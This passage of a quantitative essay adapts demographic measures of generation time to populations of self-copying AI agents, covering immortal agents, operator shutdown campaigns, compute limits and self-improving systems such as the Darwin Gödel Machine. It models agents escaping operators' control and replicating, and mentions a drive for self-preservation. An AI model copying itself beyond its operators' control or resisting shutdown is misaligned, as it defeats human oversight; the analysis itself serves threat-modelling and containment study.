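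Jonasson and colleagues showed that Coale's rule works when growth is slow because, as the growth rate moves away from zero, T_R at first changes at exactly the average of the rates at which T and T_C change. For agents that make one copy a day and have a shutdown rate of 0.9 per day, the rule gives 1.056 days and the true T_R is 1.054 days. With a shutdown rate of 0.1 per day, the rule gives 5.5 days, more than twice the true value of 2.56 days.

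### Agents that almost never stop

The measures differ more the longer agents run. The table gives illustrative values, calculated from the constant-rate formulas, for agents that copy themselves once a day on average.

| Shutdown rate d (per day) | R0 | T | T_R | T_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 day | 2.56 days | 10 days |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 day | 4.65 days | 100 days |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 day | 6.91 days | 1,000 days |
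| 0 | infinite | 1 day | infinite | infinite |

Each tenfold cut in the shutdown rate multiplies T_C by ten but adds only about 2.3 days to T_R. The cut also multiplies R0 by ten, and T_R is the time the population takes to grow by a factor of R0. At a growth rate of nearly one per day, the extra tenfold growth takes ln 10, or about 2.3, days. T_R therefore rises with the logarithm of the lifespan. Even at a shutdown rate of one in a million per day, or a mean lifespan of about 2,700 years, T_R is only 13.8 days.

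The slow rise of T_R is useful for nearly immortal agents, whose shutdown rate would be hard to measure because so few of them stop. An estimate of that rate that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts T_R by 2.3 days, but it makes T_C ten times too long or too short. However, T_R never levels off as the shutdown rate falls toward zero, so any finite T_R for a nearly immortal population depends on the small shutdown rate someone has assumed.

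An agent that copies itself once a day and has a shutdown rate of 0.001 per day has an R0 of 1,000, but it makes half of those expected copies after day 693. Steady growth until that day would multiply the population by about 10^300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth has to slow long before then, so agents could not average 1,000 copies each while the population kept growing at its initial rate.

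T_C is even less suitable for calculating growth. Giaimo and Traulsen (2023), in *Generation Time in Stage-Structured Populations under Fluctuating Environments*, note that some analyses approximate a population's growth rate from R0 using a version of T_C. This amounts to dividing ln R0 by T_C, which works when growth is slow. For agents with a shutdown rate of 0.01 per day, it gives a growth rate of 0.046 per day and a doubling time of 15 days, but the population actually doubles in about 17 hours.

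The same difficulty arises in software for ecologists. Rage, a package for the statistical language R, has a function that calculates all three measures from a matrix model, using T_R by default. According to R Documentation's *Calculate generation time from a matrix population model*, the function returns NA (a missing value) if the survival matrix is singular, "often indicating infinite life expectancy".

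The reason is easiest to see with a single class of agents that survive each time step with probability s. An agent's expected number of steps is 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s), which divides by zero if s is 1. Coste and colleagues therefore assume that every individual eventually dies. A missing value is correct for T_R and T_C, but the documentation lists no exception for T, which would be finite for a growing population of immortal agents.

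An analyst could avoid the missing value by imposing a maximum age. Jonasson and colleagues recommend setting the number of age classes to the species' maximum longevity, which is reasonable for a ringed seal that lives at most about 40 years. An immortal agent has no maximum, so the result depends on the cutoff. If each agent makes one copy a day, T_C is 50 days with a cutoff of 100 days and 500 days with a cutoff of 1,000 days. T_R rises from 4.6 to 6.9 days, and T stays at one day.

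### Which measure suits which question

Bienvenu and Legendre recommend T for studies of evolution. They suggest T_R for ecological processes, because it is defined only in terms of the whole population's growth, and T_C for studies of individuals, because it corresponds to generation time as individuals experience it.

Jonasson and colleagues recommend T for general use, especially for species whose populations often grow fast. They consider T_C useful for studying how individuals change their breeding schedules, as when seals mature later because food is scarce. They also note that T_C is easier to calculate, since T also requires an estimate of the population's growth rate.

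For agents that run for a long time, the weakest part of this advice is the recommendation to use T_R for ecology. The growth rate and the doubling time already describe how the population grows, and both remain finite even if agents never stop. T_R combines the growth rate with R0, and most of the copies counted in R0 may be ones the agents will never have room to make. T_R is more useful for agents with short lives, which have a modest R0 and make nearly all their copies during the period of steady growth.

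Bienvenu later corrected the recommendation to use T_C for individuals. τ measures how old a typical parent is when it copies, and is about half the mean lifespan when agents make many copies at a constant rate. T_C is the right measure for all the copies that a batch of agents will make. Suppose 100 agents escape their operators' control on the same day, each with a shutdown rate of 0.01 per day. Their direct copies will have parents aged 100 days on average, and half of those copies will be made after day 69. People trying to find the original agents therefore have a reason to keep searching after the first few weeks, even if the agents' descendants are making almost all the new copies by then.

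## Counting the surviving parent as one of its own copies

T_C and T_R are infinite for immortal agents because a parent that never stops never finishes making copies. A line of bacteria can also continue indefinitely, but biologists avoid this problem by usually treating a cell that divides as gone and its two daughters as new individuals. The same convention can apply to software. In the parent-replaced count, a copying event ends the parent and starts two individuals, the new copy and the agent that was already running. The count used so far, in which only the copy is new, is the parent-survives count.

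Avida, a research program in which self-copying programs compete for processor time, has a setting that determines whether copying raises the generation number of the offspring alone or of both parent and offspring. The setting is applied in *cPhenotype.cc*, a source file that sets up each new organism. A programmer's comment beside the birth time in that file reads "treating offspring and parent as siblings".

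### What the two counts give

Suppose that immortal agents copy themselves at a constant rate b. In the parent-replaced count, an individual lasts from one copying event to the next, which takes 1/b on average, and it always leaves two successors. R0 is therefore 2, and the Euler–Lotka equation becomes

2b / (r + b) = 1

This gives r = b, the same growth rate as before. The cohort parent age, T_C, is the mean wait before copying, 1/b. The R0 growth time, T_R, is the doubling time, ln 2 / b, or about 0.693/b. The ages of parents copying at a given time have the density 2b·e^(−2bx), so their mean, T, is 1/(2b).

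García-García, Genthon and Lacoste (2019), in *Linking lineage and population observables in biological branching processes*, obtained the same three values for cells that divide at a constant rate. If agents instead copy themselves at fixed intervals of length h, every individual lasts exactly h and leaves two successors, so all three measures equal h.

| Immortal agents | Constant rate b, parent-survives | Constant rate b, parent-replaced | Fixed interval h, parent-survives | Fixed interval h, parent-replaced |
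|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | infinite | 2 | infinite | 2 |
| T | 1/b | 1/(2b) | 2h | h |
| T_R | infinite | 0.693/b | infinite | h |
| T_C | infinite | 1/b | infinite | h |
| Doubling time | 0.693/b | 0.693/b | h | h |

If agents copy themselves at random times, once a day on average, the founder has made about ten copies by the tenth day. The average agent running that day has about 20 copying events in its ancestral line. In about ten of them the line passed to the new copy, and in the other ten it stayed with the parent. On the fixed schedule, if the surviving parent counts as one of its own copies, all 1,024 agents present after ten rounds are in generation 10, rather than spread over generations 0 to 10.

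The parent-survives T is twice the parent-replaced T on both schedules because a new copy and its parent have equal prospects after copying, so half of the ancestral steps go through each. A start-up time makes their prospects unequal, since the parent can copy again at once and the new copy cannot. If agents need one day to start up and then copy once a day, T is 2.76 days in the parent-survives count and exactly one day in the parent-replaced count. The surviving parent has 1.76 times the reproductive value of its new copy, so ancestral lines stay with the parent more often than they move to the copy.

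### The doubling time as a generation time

Microbiologists often use "generation time" and "doubling time" interchangeably. The table shows that, by any of the three definitions of generation time, the two are equal when copying replaces the parent, every individual copies after the same interval, and none shuts down.

Random division timing makes the mean generation time differ from the doubling time. García-García and colleagues compared two ways of sampling cells to calculate the mean. One follows a single cell and picks a daughter at random at each division, and the other samples cells across the whole family tree. If cells divide at a constant rate b, the first gives a mean of 1/b and the second gives 1/(2b), with the doubling time between them. In simulations of cells whose division rate rises with size, both means approached the doubling time as the rate rose more steeply, because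 the cells then divided at more regular intervals.

The ordering can fail if division depends on age and a daughter tends to divide about as fast as its mother. This resemblance is hard to avoid when a surviving parent agent is counted as one of its own copies. If some agents copy faster than others throughout their lives, a fast agent's successors include the agent itself, so consecutive generations resemble each other even if new copies inherit nothing.

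Shutdowns also separate the doubling time from T_R. With a constant shutdown rate d, an individual may stop before it copies, and the parent-replaced measures become

R0 = 2b / (b + d),  T = 1/(2b),  T_R = ln R0 / (b − d)  and  T_C = 1/(b + d)

With one copy a day and a shutdown rate of 0.1 per day, R0 is 1.82, T_R is 0.66 days and the doubling time is 0.77 days. As in the parent-survives count, R0 is above 1 exactly when the copying rate b exceeds the shutdown rate d, but here it cannot exceed 2. For immortal agents it is 2 whether they copy every hour or every year, so counting the parent as a copy keeps R0 finite but loses most of the information in it.

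### Two clocks

Öcal and Stumpf call the difficulty behind these figures the two-clock problem. A population's size is roughly R0^n after n generations and roughly e^(rt) after a time t. Individuals take different times to reproduce, so members of the nth generation appear at different times.

The gap between the clocks can be large. In the parent-replaced count of immortal agents that copy once a day on average, generation 10 has 1,024 members, whose average start time is day 10. The expected population on day 10 is 22,026. Lines that copied quickly are well past generation 10 by then and make up most of the population.

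Öcal and Stumpf connect the clocks through two functions. The first, κ_N(α), is the logarithm of R0 after an extra shutdown rate α applies to everyone. The other, κ_T(ξ), is the population's growth rate when only a fraction e^(−ξ) of new individuals ever start. Over the long run, each function undoes the other:

κ_T(κ_N(α)) = α

For constant rates and the parent-survives count, the functions are

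κ_N(α) = ln(b / (d + α))  and  κ_T(ξ) = b·e^(−ξ) − d

and substituting one into the other confirms the identity. To illustrate, let agents copy once a day and have a shutdown rate of 0.1 per day. An extra shutdown rate of 0.4 per day cuts R0 from 10 to 2. The identity then implies that blocking half of all new copies, with no extra shutdowns, leaves a growth rate of 0.4 per day. Direct calculation agrees, since 0.5 − 0.1 is 0.4.

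The parent-replaced count gives the same result with different numbers. An extra shutdown rate of 0.4 per day lowers R0 to 4/3. If only three quarters of new individuals start, counting surviving parents as new individuals, the population again grows at 0.4 per day. In both counts, R0 falls to 1 when the extra shutdown rate is 0.9 per day, which is the population's growth rate without extra shutdowns. The Euler–Lotka equation expresses this condition, that R0 equals 1 when the extra shutdown rate equals the growth rate.

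The framework also yields an inequality:

ln R0 ≥ r·T

Here T is the mean generation length along surviving lineages. For agents that are all alike, the inequality is again T ≤ T_R, but Öcal and Stumpf prove it for populations whose members differ and pass on their differences. In the parent-survives count, it gives no bound for immortal agents, because ln R0 is infinite. In the parent-replaced count, it becomes r·T ≤ ln 2, so the mean generation length along a surviving lineage cannot exceed the doubling time, whatever the timing of the copies.

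The parent-replaced count has another advantage. Öcal and Stumpf calculate population size from individual lineages with a formula that is exact only if individuals produce all their offspring at once and then die. For repeated breeders, the formula may underestimate the population, by at most a constant factor if each individual can have only a limited number of offspring. An immortal agent has no such limit, but the parent-replaced count treats it as a succession of individuals that each reproduce once, as the formula requires.

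They use this method in a model of red squirrels, which breed about every six months and have two young per litter on average. Because a squirrel can breed again, they count the parent as an additional offspring, so each litter counts as three new individuals on average. The squirrels in the model do not age, and the simulation removes them only when the population exceeds a cap, choosing them at random.

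The model's parameters imply a mean generation length of 5.8 months if the surviving parent counts as a new individual. If only the young count, the figure is 8.7 months, because a third of the steps back along a lineage stay with the same squirrel. The difference is smaller when litters are larger. For agents that start nine copies at a time, T is only a ninth longer if the parent counts as surviving than if it counts as replaced.

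### Generations that advance in step

A model can also make the two clocks identical by design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes a population of programs that design their own successors. The possible programs form an infinite tree, and each program suggests descendants with certain probabilities. A program's fitness is the amount of computing that humans give it. At every step the whole population moves to a new generation, so after t steps every running program is t generations from the root. T, T_R and T_C all equal one step.

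In this model, an agent can go on running only as one of its own descendants, as in the parent-replaced count. Harris has a concept that looks suited to the purpose, the locked copy. A program has a "locked ray" if it gives rise to an endless, unbranched sequence of copies of itself that meets three conditions:

- The sequence is evolutionarily closed, meaning that every descendant of a member is also a member.
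- All the copies have the same fitness.
- Each copy produces the next one with probability 1.

The population satisfies "η-locking" if, for some fixed η above zero, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value. Without these assumptions, fitness can fall towards zero.

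A surviving parent cannot be treated as a locked copy, although in both cases the same program is present at every step with the same fitness. A running parent may still make a modified copy, which a locked copy can no longer do. A locked copy also multiplies. With a fitness of 2, it becomes two identical programs after one step, four after two steps and 1,024 after ten, while the running parent is still one agent. The convergence proof depends on this multiplication, because the fittest locked lines have to outgrow everything else.

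A weaker condition, "η-preservation", fits better. It requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a descendant at least as fit as itself, and Harris notes that a program can meet it by suggesting itself. Consider an immortal agent that makes one copy per step and whose fitness does not fall. Its fitness is 2 and one of its two descendants is itself, so η is one half. Harris shows that under this condition the population's long-run growth factor per step is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. If 2 is the highest, the guaranteed factor is 1, which means only that the population does not shrink in the long run, and we already knew that because the agents do not die. Average fitness need not converge under η-preservation, and in one of Harris's examples it alternates forever between two values.

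Immortality keeps a successful agent in existence, but its kind becomes common only if at least some of its copies are faithful and their copies are faithful too.

### Is the choice of count arbitrary?

Bienvenu and Legendre note that the line between reproduction and survival depends on the biological setting and the question. For example, a researcher may or may not count vegetative reproduction, in which a plant grows new plants from its own tissue, as reproduction. Their formula for generation time is T = λvw / (vFw). Moving an event from survival to reproduction changes F, the table of new individuals, but not the growth factor λ, which depends on the sum of F and the survival table. For immortal agents that make one copy per step, counting the surviving parent as a new copy doubles F and cuts T from two steps to one.

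The table compares the counts over 100 days for illustrative agents that copy once a day and have a shutdown rate of 0.1 per day. Each new copy has a 1% chance of carrying a change, and the parent does not change. The last two rows are for a variant whose growth rate is 0.01 per day higher than the other agents'.

| | Parent-survives | Parent-replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0.9 per day | 0.9 per day |
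| Doubling time | 18.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| R0 | 10 | 1.82 |
| Generations in 100 days | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of a change per generation, along a lineage | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected changes along a lineage in 100 days | 1 | 1 |
| Variant's advantage per generation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Growth of the variant relative to the others in 100 days | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold |

In the parent-replaced count, the change per generation halves because half of the generations on a lineage pass through the unchanged parent. Applying the 1% chance to all 200 generations would double the predicted number of changes. The advantage per generation also halves, because it is roughly the lead in growth rate multiplied by the generation length, which is half as long in this count. Each figure is correct only when used with a number of generations from the same count.

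R0 carries a similar risk. The share of new individuals that must be blocked to stop growth, 1 − 1/R0, is 90% in the parent-survives count but 45% in the parent-replaced count. The 45% applies to surviving parents as well as new copies, so meeting it means shutting down nearly half of the parents each time they copy, in addition to blocking nearly half of the new copies. Blocking only 45% of copying attempts would leave the population growing at 0.45 per day.

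The choice therefore makes no difference to growth, but one count can fit the way change arises better than the other. Both daughters of a dividing cell can carry new mutations, so every lineage can change at each division it passes through. If an agent writes a modified copy and itself stays the same, a lineage can change only when it moves to a copy, and the parent-survives count has exactly one such move per generation. An agent could also divide like a cell, for example by saving its state, stopping, and restarting as two instances that each receive new instructions.

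Claims about how many generations evolution needs must also say whether a surviving parent counts as one of its own copies. At a fixed 50 minutes per copy, a thousand generations take five weeks if it does and ten weeks if it does not. Either way, a lineage passes through about 500 newly made copies in five weeks.

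## Shutdowns and limits on numbers

In most of the examples so far, there was always enough computing power for another copy. In practice, people shut some agents down and computing power runs out. Both slow a population's growth, but they affect the three measures of generation time differently, and some can change even when the typical time between a parent's creation and its copy's creation does not.

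### Shutdowns that ignore age

If operators start a removal campaign that adds the same shutdown rate for agents of every age, the growth rate falls by exactly the added rate and T does not change. This follows from the Euler–Lotka equation discussed earlier.

If operators switch off 90% of all agents at random in a single purge, the age distribution also stays the same, because every age group shrinks by the same factor. A population growing at 0.9 per day makes up the loss in 2.6 days.

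The other two measures do change, because they also count the copies that agents would have made late in life. If a campaign raises the shutdown rate from 0.001 to 0.5 per day among agents that copy themselves once a day, T stays at one day, but T_R falls from 6.9 days to 1.39 and T_C falls from 1,000 days to 2. Someone tracking T_C would conclude that generations had become 500 times shorter, although a typical line of descent still passes through one generation a day.

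### Shutdowns at a fixed age, and blocked copies

Some agents, such as those with a fixed computing budget, stop at a predictable age. Let every agent run for exactly L days and copy itself at a constant rate b until then. The Euler–Lotka equation gives

b (1 − e^(−rL)) = r  and  T = L − (bL − 1)/r

If each agent makes one copy a day and stops after two days, the population grows at a rate of 0.797 per day. T is 0.745 days, T_R is 0.87 days and T_C is one day. Without a limit, T would be one day. The limit shortens T because no parent is older than two days. It also slows growth, which lengthens T, but by a smaller amount. Longer limits have much less effect, and if agents stop after ten days, T is within 0.1% of one day.

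An age limit of two days also slows growth much less than random shutdowns that give the same mean lifespan. With random shutdowns at a rate of 0.5 per day, agents still run for two days and make two copies on average, but the population grows at only 0.5 per day. About 39% of agents stop within their first day, before they have much chance to copy.

Operators can also prevent copies from starting. In an immortal population, blocking half of all copies halves the copying rate, so T doubles. The table compares three interventions in an illustrative population where each agent copies itself once a day and the shutdown rate is 0.1 per day. Each intervention cuts the growth rate from 0.9 to 0.4 per day.

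| Intervention | Growth rate (per day) | T | T_R | T_C | Generations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1 day | 2.56 days | 10 days | 100 |
| Extra shutdown rate of 0.5 per day at every age | 0.4 | 1 day | 1.28 days | 1.67 days | 100 |
| Half of all copies blocked | 0.4 | 2 days | 4.02 days | 10 days | 50 |
| Every agent stopped at 1.39 days | 0.4 | 0.61 days | 0.65 days | 0.68 days | 163 |

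The last column gives the number of generations in a typical line of descent, which is 100 days divided by T. All three interventions slow population growth equally, but the age limit produces more than three times as many generations as blocking does. Blocking doubles the length of a generation, but T_C stays at ten days.

### The mean age when copying rates change

The formulas so far require steady growth. Another equation describes how ages change when the copying rate varies over time, provided that all agents copy and stop at rates that do not depend on their age. The parents are then a random sample of the running agents, so their mean age equals that of the whole population.

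Let N be the number of agents and a their mean age, so that their ages add up to Na. Time adds one day per day to each agent's age, which raises the total by N per day. New copies have age zero and add nothing. Shutdowns remove dN agents per day, with a mean age of a, so they lower the total by dNa per day:

d(Na)/dt = N − dNa

The number of agents changes at the rate (b − d)N. Expanding the left-hand side gives N·da/dt + a(b − d)N, and dividing by N leaves

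da/dt = 1 − b(t)·a

The mean age does not depend on the shutdown rate, even if that rate varies from day to day. Every agent ages at the same pace, and only new copies lower the average. If the copying rate stays constant, the mean age settles at 1/b, the value of T found earlier.

An equation in the appendix to Giaimo and Traulsen describes populations that change in discrete steps and may have several life stages. When rates do not depend on age or stage, it implies that the mean age at the next step is one step plus the present mean age multiplied by the share of the next population that is not new.

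The expected number of generations in a line of descent over a period is the integral of the copying rate b(t) over that period. In a short time Δt, a fraction b·Δt of the running agents are new copies, so a line traced backwards has that chance of moving from a copy to its parent.

### A population that fills its compute

Suppose there is room for a million agents, and one founder's descendants fill it in about two weeks by copying themselves once a day on average. If nobody shuts any agents down, copying then stops, so b is zero and the mean age rises by one day per day. T has no value, because no agent is copying itself. A hundred days later, the agents are about 101 days old on average. If one more machine becomes available then, the copy that fills it will have a parent about 101 days old.

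The average agent in this population is 13.4 generations from the founder, and that number no longer rises. R0 calculated from the growth phase is infinite, but a population of one million agents that began with one founder has made 999,999 copies in total, an average of slightly less than one per agent.

Suppose instead that each agent has a chance d per day of stopping, and another agent immediately copies itself into the empty place. The copying rate b then equals d, R0 is 1 and the population stays the same size. T, which is 1/b, now equals T_C, which is 1/d. T_R becomes ln 1 divided by zero, which is undefined, but it approaches 1/d as growth slows to zero. If one agent in a hundred stops each day, 1/d is 100 days.

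The mean age of parents takes a long time to reach that value. If it is one day when the compute fills up, then t days later it is 100 − 99e^(−t/100) days, and it reaches 95 days only after about 300 days. However, as soon as the compute is full, a line of descent passes through one generation per 100 days on average, although the first copies made after that still have young parents. The mean parent age on a given day can therefore be a poor guide to how fast generations are passing on that day.

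A removal campaign shortens generations when the population is full. Raising the shutdown rate from 0.001 to 0.5 per day leaves T unchanged while the population grows freely. If compute is full and agents refill every empty place, the same increase cuts all three measures of generation time from 1,000 days to two. A line that passed through about one generation in three years now passes through more than 180 a year. Agents also compete to fill each place that opens. Operators can prevent this by removing the machine along with the agent, so that no place opens.

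### Good and bad periods

The amount of available compute may also fluctuate. Giaimo and Traulsen extended T to populations in fluctuating environments. Their measure is the inverse of the long-run average share of the population that is new, with each new individual weighted by its reproductive value. They proved that this equals a weighted average of parents' ages, with more weight on periods that produce more new reproductive value.

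One study used published data on weedy oilseed rape to test whether biologists could simply calculate generation time for the average environment. In a good year, which comes with probability one in ten, a flowering plant leaves almost 15 new flowering plants. In a bad year it rarely leaves one, and seeds tend to survive without growing into flowering plants. With the environment varying this much, the generation time was about three times the value for the average environment. Lines of descent probably spend many bad years as seeds.

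For agents, the size of the error depends on whether a new copy can itself copy before the good period ends. Suppose agents never stop and compute is available on only one day in ten, the good day. If every agent, including each new copy, copies at a rate of ten per day on the good day, the average rate is one per day and the generation time is one day, as under steady conditions. If each agent instead starts ten copies at once, and those copies must wait until the next good day to copy, a line of descent can pass through at most one generation per good day. The chance that it passes through one is 10 in 11, because ten of every 11 agents are new after the copying. The generation time is 11 days, whereas a model of the average day, in which each agent starts one copy, gives two days.

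Because growth influences these estimates, Jonasson and colleagues advise dating the divergence of species with data collected when a population is growing at its most typical rate. For a declining species, they advise collecting data during the decline, although common recommendations favour data from before the disturbance. Likewise, a generation time of one day, measured while agents were spreading freely, would be badly wrong once they had filled the available compute.

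### A fixed number of new agents at a time

A population can also grow non-exponentially, for instance when a budget allows one new agent per step. Suppose each new agent's parent is equally likely to be any of the agents made so far. After t steps there are about t agents, so the copying rate per agent is about 1/t. The mean-age equation then gives a mean parent age of t/2, or half the elapsed time. This mean keeps rising, so the population has no fixed generation time.

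The expected generation number of the newest agent also follows from a short calculation. Number the founder 0, and let D_n be the expected generation number of the nth copy. It is one more than the average over all earlier agents, which gives

D_n = D_(n−1) + 1/n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This sum is close to ln n + 0.58. The 80th copy is about 5 generations from the founder, the thousandth about 7.5 and the millionth about 14.4. If the agents are immortal and all copy at the same rate, these figures depend only on the number of copies, not on how fast they are made. Each extra generation requires about 2.7 times as many agents. An exponentially growing population grows that much in a fixed time, but a population that gains one agent per step takes longer for each successive generation.

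In practice, this kind of process therefore cannot reach the thousands of generations of selection that Boudry considers necessary for a drive for self-preservation. It would have to make about 10^434 agents before the newest one was, on average, a thousand generations deep.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-improving coding system over which Boudry and his critics disagree, works much like this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) ran it for 80 iterations on each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and each iteration produced one new agent. The program adds a new agent to its archive if the agent can still edit code, and never removes it. The archive stores the agents' code, not running instances, but any agent in it can become a parent at any time, as the calculation above requires.

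The program does not choose parents evenly. An agent that solves a share α of its benchmark tasks and already has n working children receives the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children is about 42 times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth of them and has three. Both parts of the rule tend to favour recent agents, which have had less time to gain children and may score higher. This should make parents younger and lineages deeper than under even sampling. The penalty for children has a sizeable effect by itself. If all agents had the same score, the Euler–Lotka equation implies that a line would eventually gain about 1.4 generations, instead of one, each time the archive grew 2.7-fold.

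The actual lineages are short. An appendix to the study lists the successive code changes that led to the best agent on each benchmark, six for SWE-bench and four for Polyglot. The SWE-bench changes include a check that rejects empty solutions, a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that generates several solutions and picks the best. If each change came from one copying event, the best SWE-bench agent is six generations from the founder after a run of about two weeks.

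Choosing parents from the archive with equal probability would give similar numbers. On SWE-bench, 41 of the 80 new agents (about 51%) entered the archive, and the last of 41 agents would be 4.3 generations deep on average. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), an analysis of the system's public logs, reports a share of 75% on Polyglot, which corresponds to an average depth of 4.7. Two lineages, each chosen for its final score, are too few to show whether the selection rule made lines deeper, but counting each iteration as a generation would overstate their depth at least 13-fold.

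Lines gain generations much faster when new agents replace old ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, in which only the latest working agent could be a parent. On SWE-bench, 32.5% of its 80 attempts produced a working agent, giving a line of about 26 generations. That was over four times as many as in the full system's best line, but the version without an archive reached a best score of only 23%, against 50% for the full system. Every working agent replaced its parent whatever its score, so the extra generations came without selection for higher scores.

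Replacement can also depend on performance. *AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system with three places, each holding the best solution found there so far. A new agent competes with the occupant of one place, and the loser is removed. In 16 runs of at most 20 rounds, agents that inherited material from a parent won 505 contests, or about ten or eleven per place in each run. Each win adds roughly one generation to the line in that place. An archive that kept all of a run's 50 or so agents and sampled them evenly would reach a depth of only about 4.5 generations. Like a full population, the system has short generations because old agents are replaced quickly.

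The Darwin Gödel Machine's successors in 2026 have kept its archive of agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) chooses parents by the pooled success rate of an agent and all its descendants. An early agent with successful descendants can therefore remain a likely parent after newer agents have overtaken it, which would tend to keep parents old. The search also uses many of its steps to test existing agents instead of making new ones. In one experiment, 125 evaluations produced archives of about 21 or 22 agents. Choosing parents with equal probability gives a depth of less than four generations in archives of that size.

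In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents, but their rule for choosing parents still favours agents with high scores and few working children. They ran 80 iterations on Polyglot and 100 on a combination of paper review and robotics. If every existing agent were equally likely to be chosen as a parent, the last of 100 agents would be at most 5.2 generations deep on average. To find agents worth transferring to a new task, they looked for those whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to gains that took more generations. They reasoned that a gain made many modifications later is weaker evidence about the original agent.

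## Working out generation time from records of copying

The formulas so far take the copying and shutdown rates as given. For a real population, someone would have to work them out from logs of when each agent started, which agent started it, and when it stopped, if it has. The date the logs end also matters, because an agent still running then may copy itself again.

Calculating T requires only each agent's start time and parent. The copy's start time minus the parent's is the parent's age at copying, and T is the average of these ages over copies made at about the same time. T_C is the average over every copy that a batch of agents ever makes. Bienvenu calls this straightforward with complete census data, but the data are complete only once every agent in the batch has stopped. Calculating T_R requires the growth rate, which comes from counting the running agents on two dates, and R0, which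 again requires data on agents that have stopped.

### A record of eight agents

Suppose that a founder and all its descendants copy themselves every hour and never stop. After three hours there are eight agents.

| Agent | Parent | Start time (hours) | Copies made so far | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
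| E | A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| F | B | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| G | C | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| H | D | 3 | 0 | 3 |

E, F, G and H started at hour 3, when their parents were 3, 2, 1 and 1 hours old, so the mean parent age is 1.75 hours. For agents started at hour 4, the mean is 1.875 hours. The gap between the mean and 2 hours, the T found earlier for this schedule, halves with each further hour.

The average over all seven copies is 1.57 hours, which is low because the earliest copies could only have young parents. By hour 10 the average is 1.99 hours, so the early copies no longer affect it much.

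The family tree gives T even without start times. The eight agents have a mean generation number of 1.5 after three hours, so T is two hours. If agents copy at random times, the mean is about one generation too low, as explained earlier, so it is better to measure it on two dates and divide the time between them by the increase in the mean.

### Lives that have not finished

An analyst might take R0 to be the number of copies the founder has made so far, since the founder has the longest history. The population doubles every hour, so r is ln 2 per hour. When the founder has made three copies, T_R is ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.6 hours. After ten hours it has made ten copies, and T_R is 3.3 hours.

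| Hours observed | Mean parent age of the newest copies | T_C from the founder's copies so far | T_R from the founder's copies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 hours | 2 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 10 | 2.00 hours | 5.5 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 24 | 2.00 hours | 12.5 hours | 4.6 hours |
| True value | 2 hours | infinite | infinite |

The two lifetime estimates grow with the length of observation and never settle. At hour 3, T_R is below T, which is a warning sign because this is impossible in a steadily growing population. By hour 10, T_R is no longer below T, and 3.3 hours looks like a reasonable answer.

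Averaging over all eight agents is worse, because they have made seven copies, and taking 7/8 as R0 gives a T_R of about minus 12 minutes.

A sounder method is to divide the number of copies made at each age by the number of agents that reached that age. All four agents that reached one hour copied themselves then, as did both that reached two hours and the one that reached three. The copying rate is therefore one copy per agent per hour up to an age of three hours, and unknown after that.

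By hour 10, the agents have run for 1,023 agent-hours without a shutdown. If the shutdown rate is the same at every age, it is probably below 0.003 per hour, which would make T_C at least 340 hours. But only 31 of those agent-hours come from agents more than five hours old, and the record would look the same if every agent had a budget that ran out after a day.

### Looking backward and forward in epidemics

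Epidemiologists have the same problem with infections. Their generation interval is the time from a person's infection to when that person infects someone else, and it corresponds to the parent's age at copying. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* (Champredon and Dushoff, 2015) distinguishes forward intervals, which follow a group of infectors to see when they infect others, from backward intervals, which start with a group of new cases and look up when their infectors caught the disease. Early in an outbreak, the mean forward interval corresponds to T_C and the mean backward interval to T.

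The interval between an infector and a new case is the same measured from either end, but the forward and backward averages differ because they cover different pairs. In a growing outbreak, most new cases were infected by someone who was recently infected, just as most new copies have a young parent, so backward intervals are short. Recent infectors have also not finished infecting others, so a record that ends today lacks their longest intervals.

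Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, calculated the error from mistaking backward intervals for forward ones in an outbreak resembling the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. They assumed an R0 of 1.7 and a mean forward interval of 15 days, which give a mean backward interval of 12.6 days. An analyst who made this mistake but knew the correct growth rate would estimate R0 at 1.57, which is 8% too low. If the analyst knew the correct R0 instead, they would overestimate the growth rate by 19%.

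The error can be much larger for agents. With constant copying and shutdown rates, combining backward intervals with the true R0 gives a growth rate that is too high by a factor of R0. For agents that copy once a day and have a shutdown rate of 0.1 per day, the result is 9 per day instead of 0.9. Combining backward intervals with the true growth rate gives an R0 of 1.9 instead of 10. Backward intervals are the right data for T and are a problem only for estimating R0 or T_C.

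*Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* (Park, Champredon and Dushoff, 2020) tested two corrections on 100 simulated outbreaks. The first weights each observed interval x by e^(rx), where r is the growth rate, to cancel the effect of growth. The second models when each infector infects others, up to the date the record ends. Uncorrected intervals led to severe underestimates of R0. Both corrections were right on average, but weighting gave more variable results because a few long intervals or an error in r could distort it.

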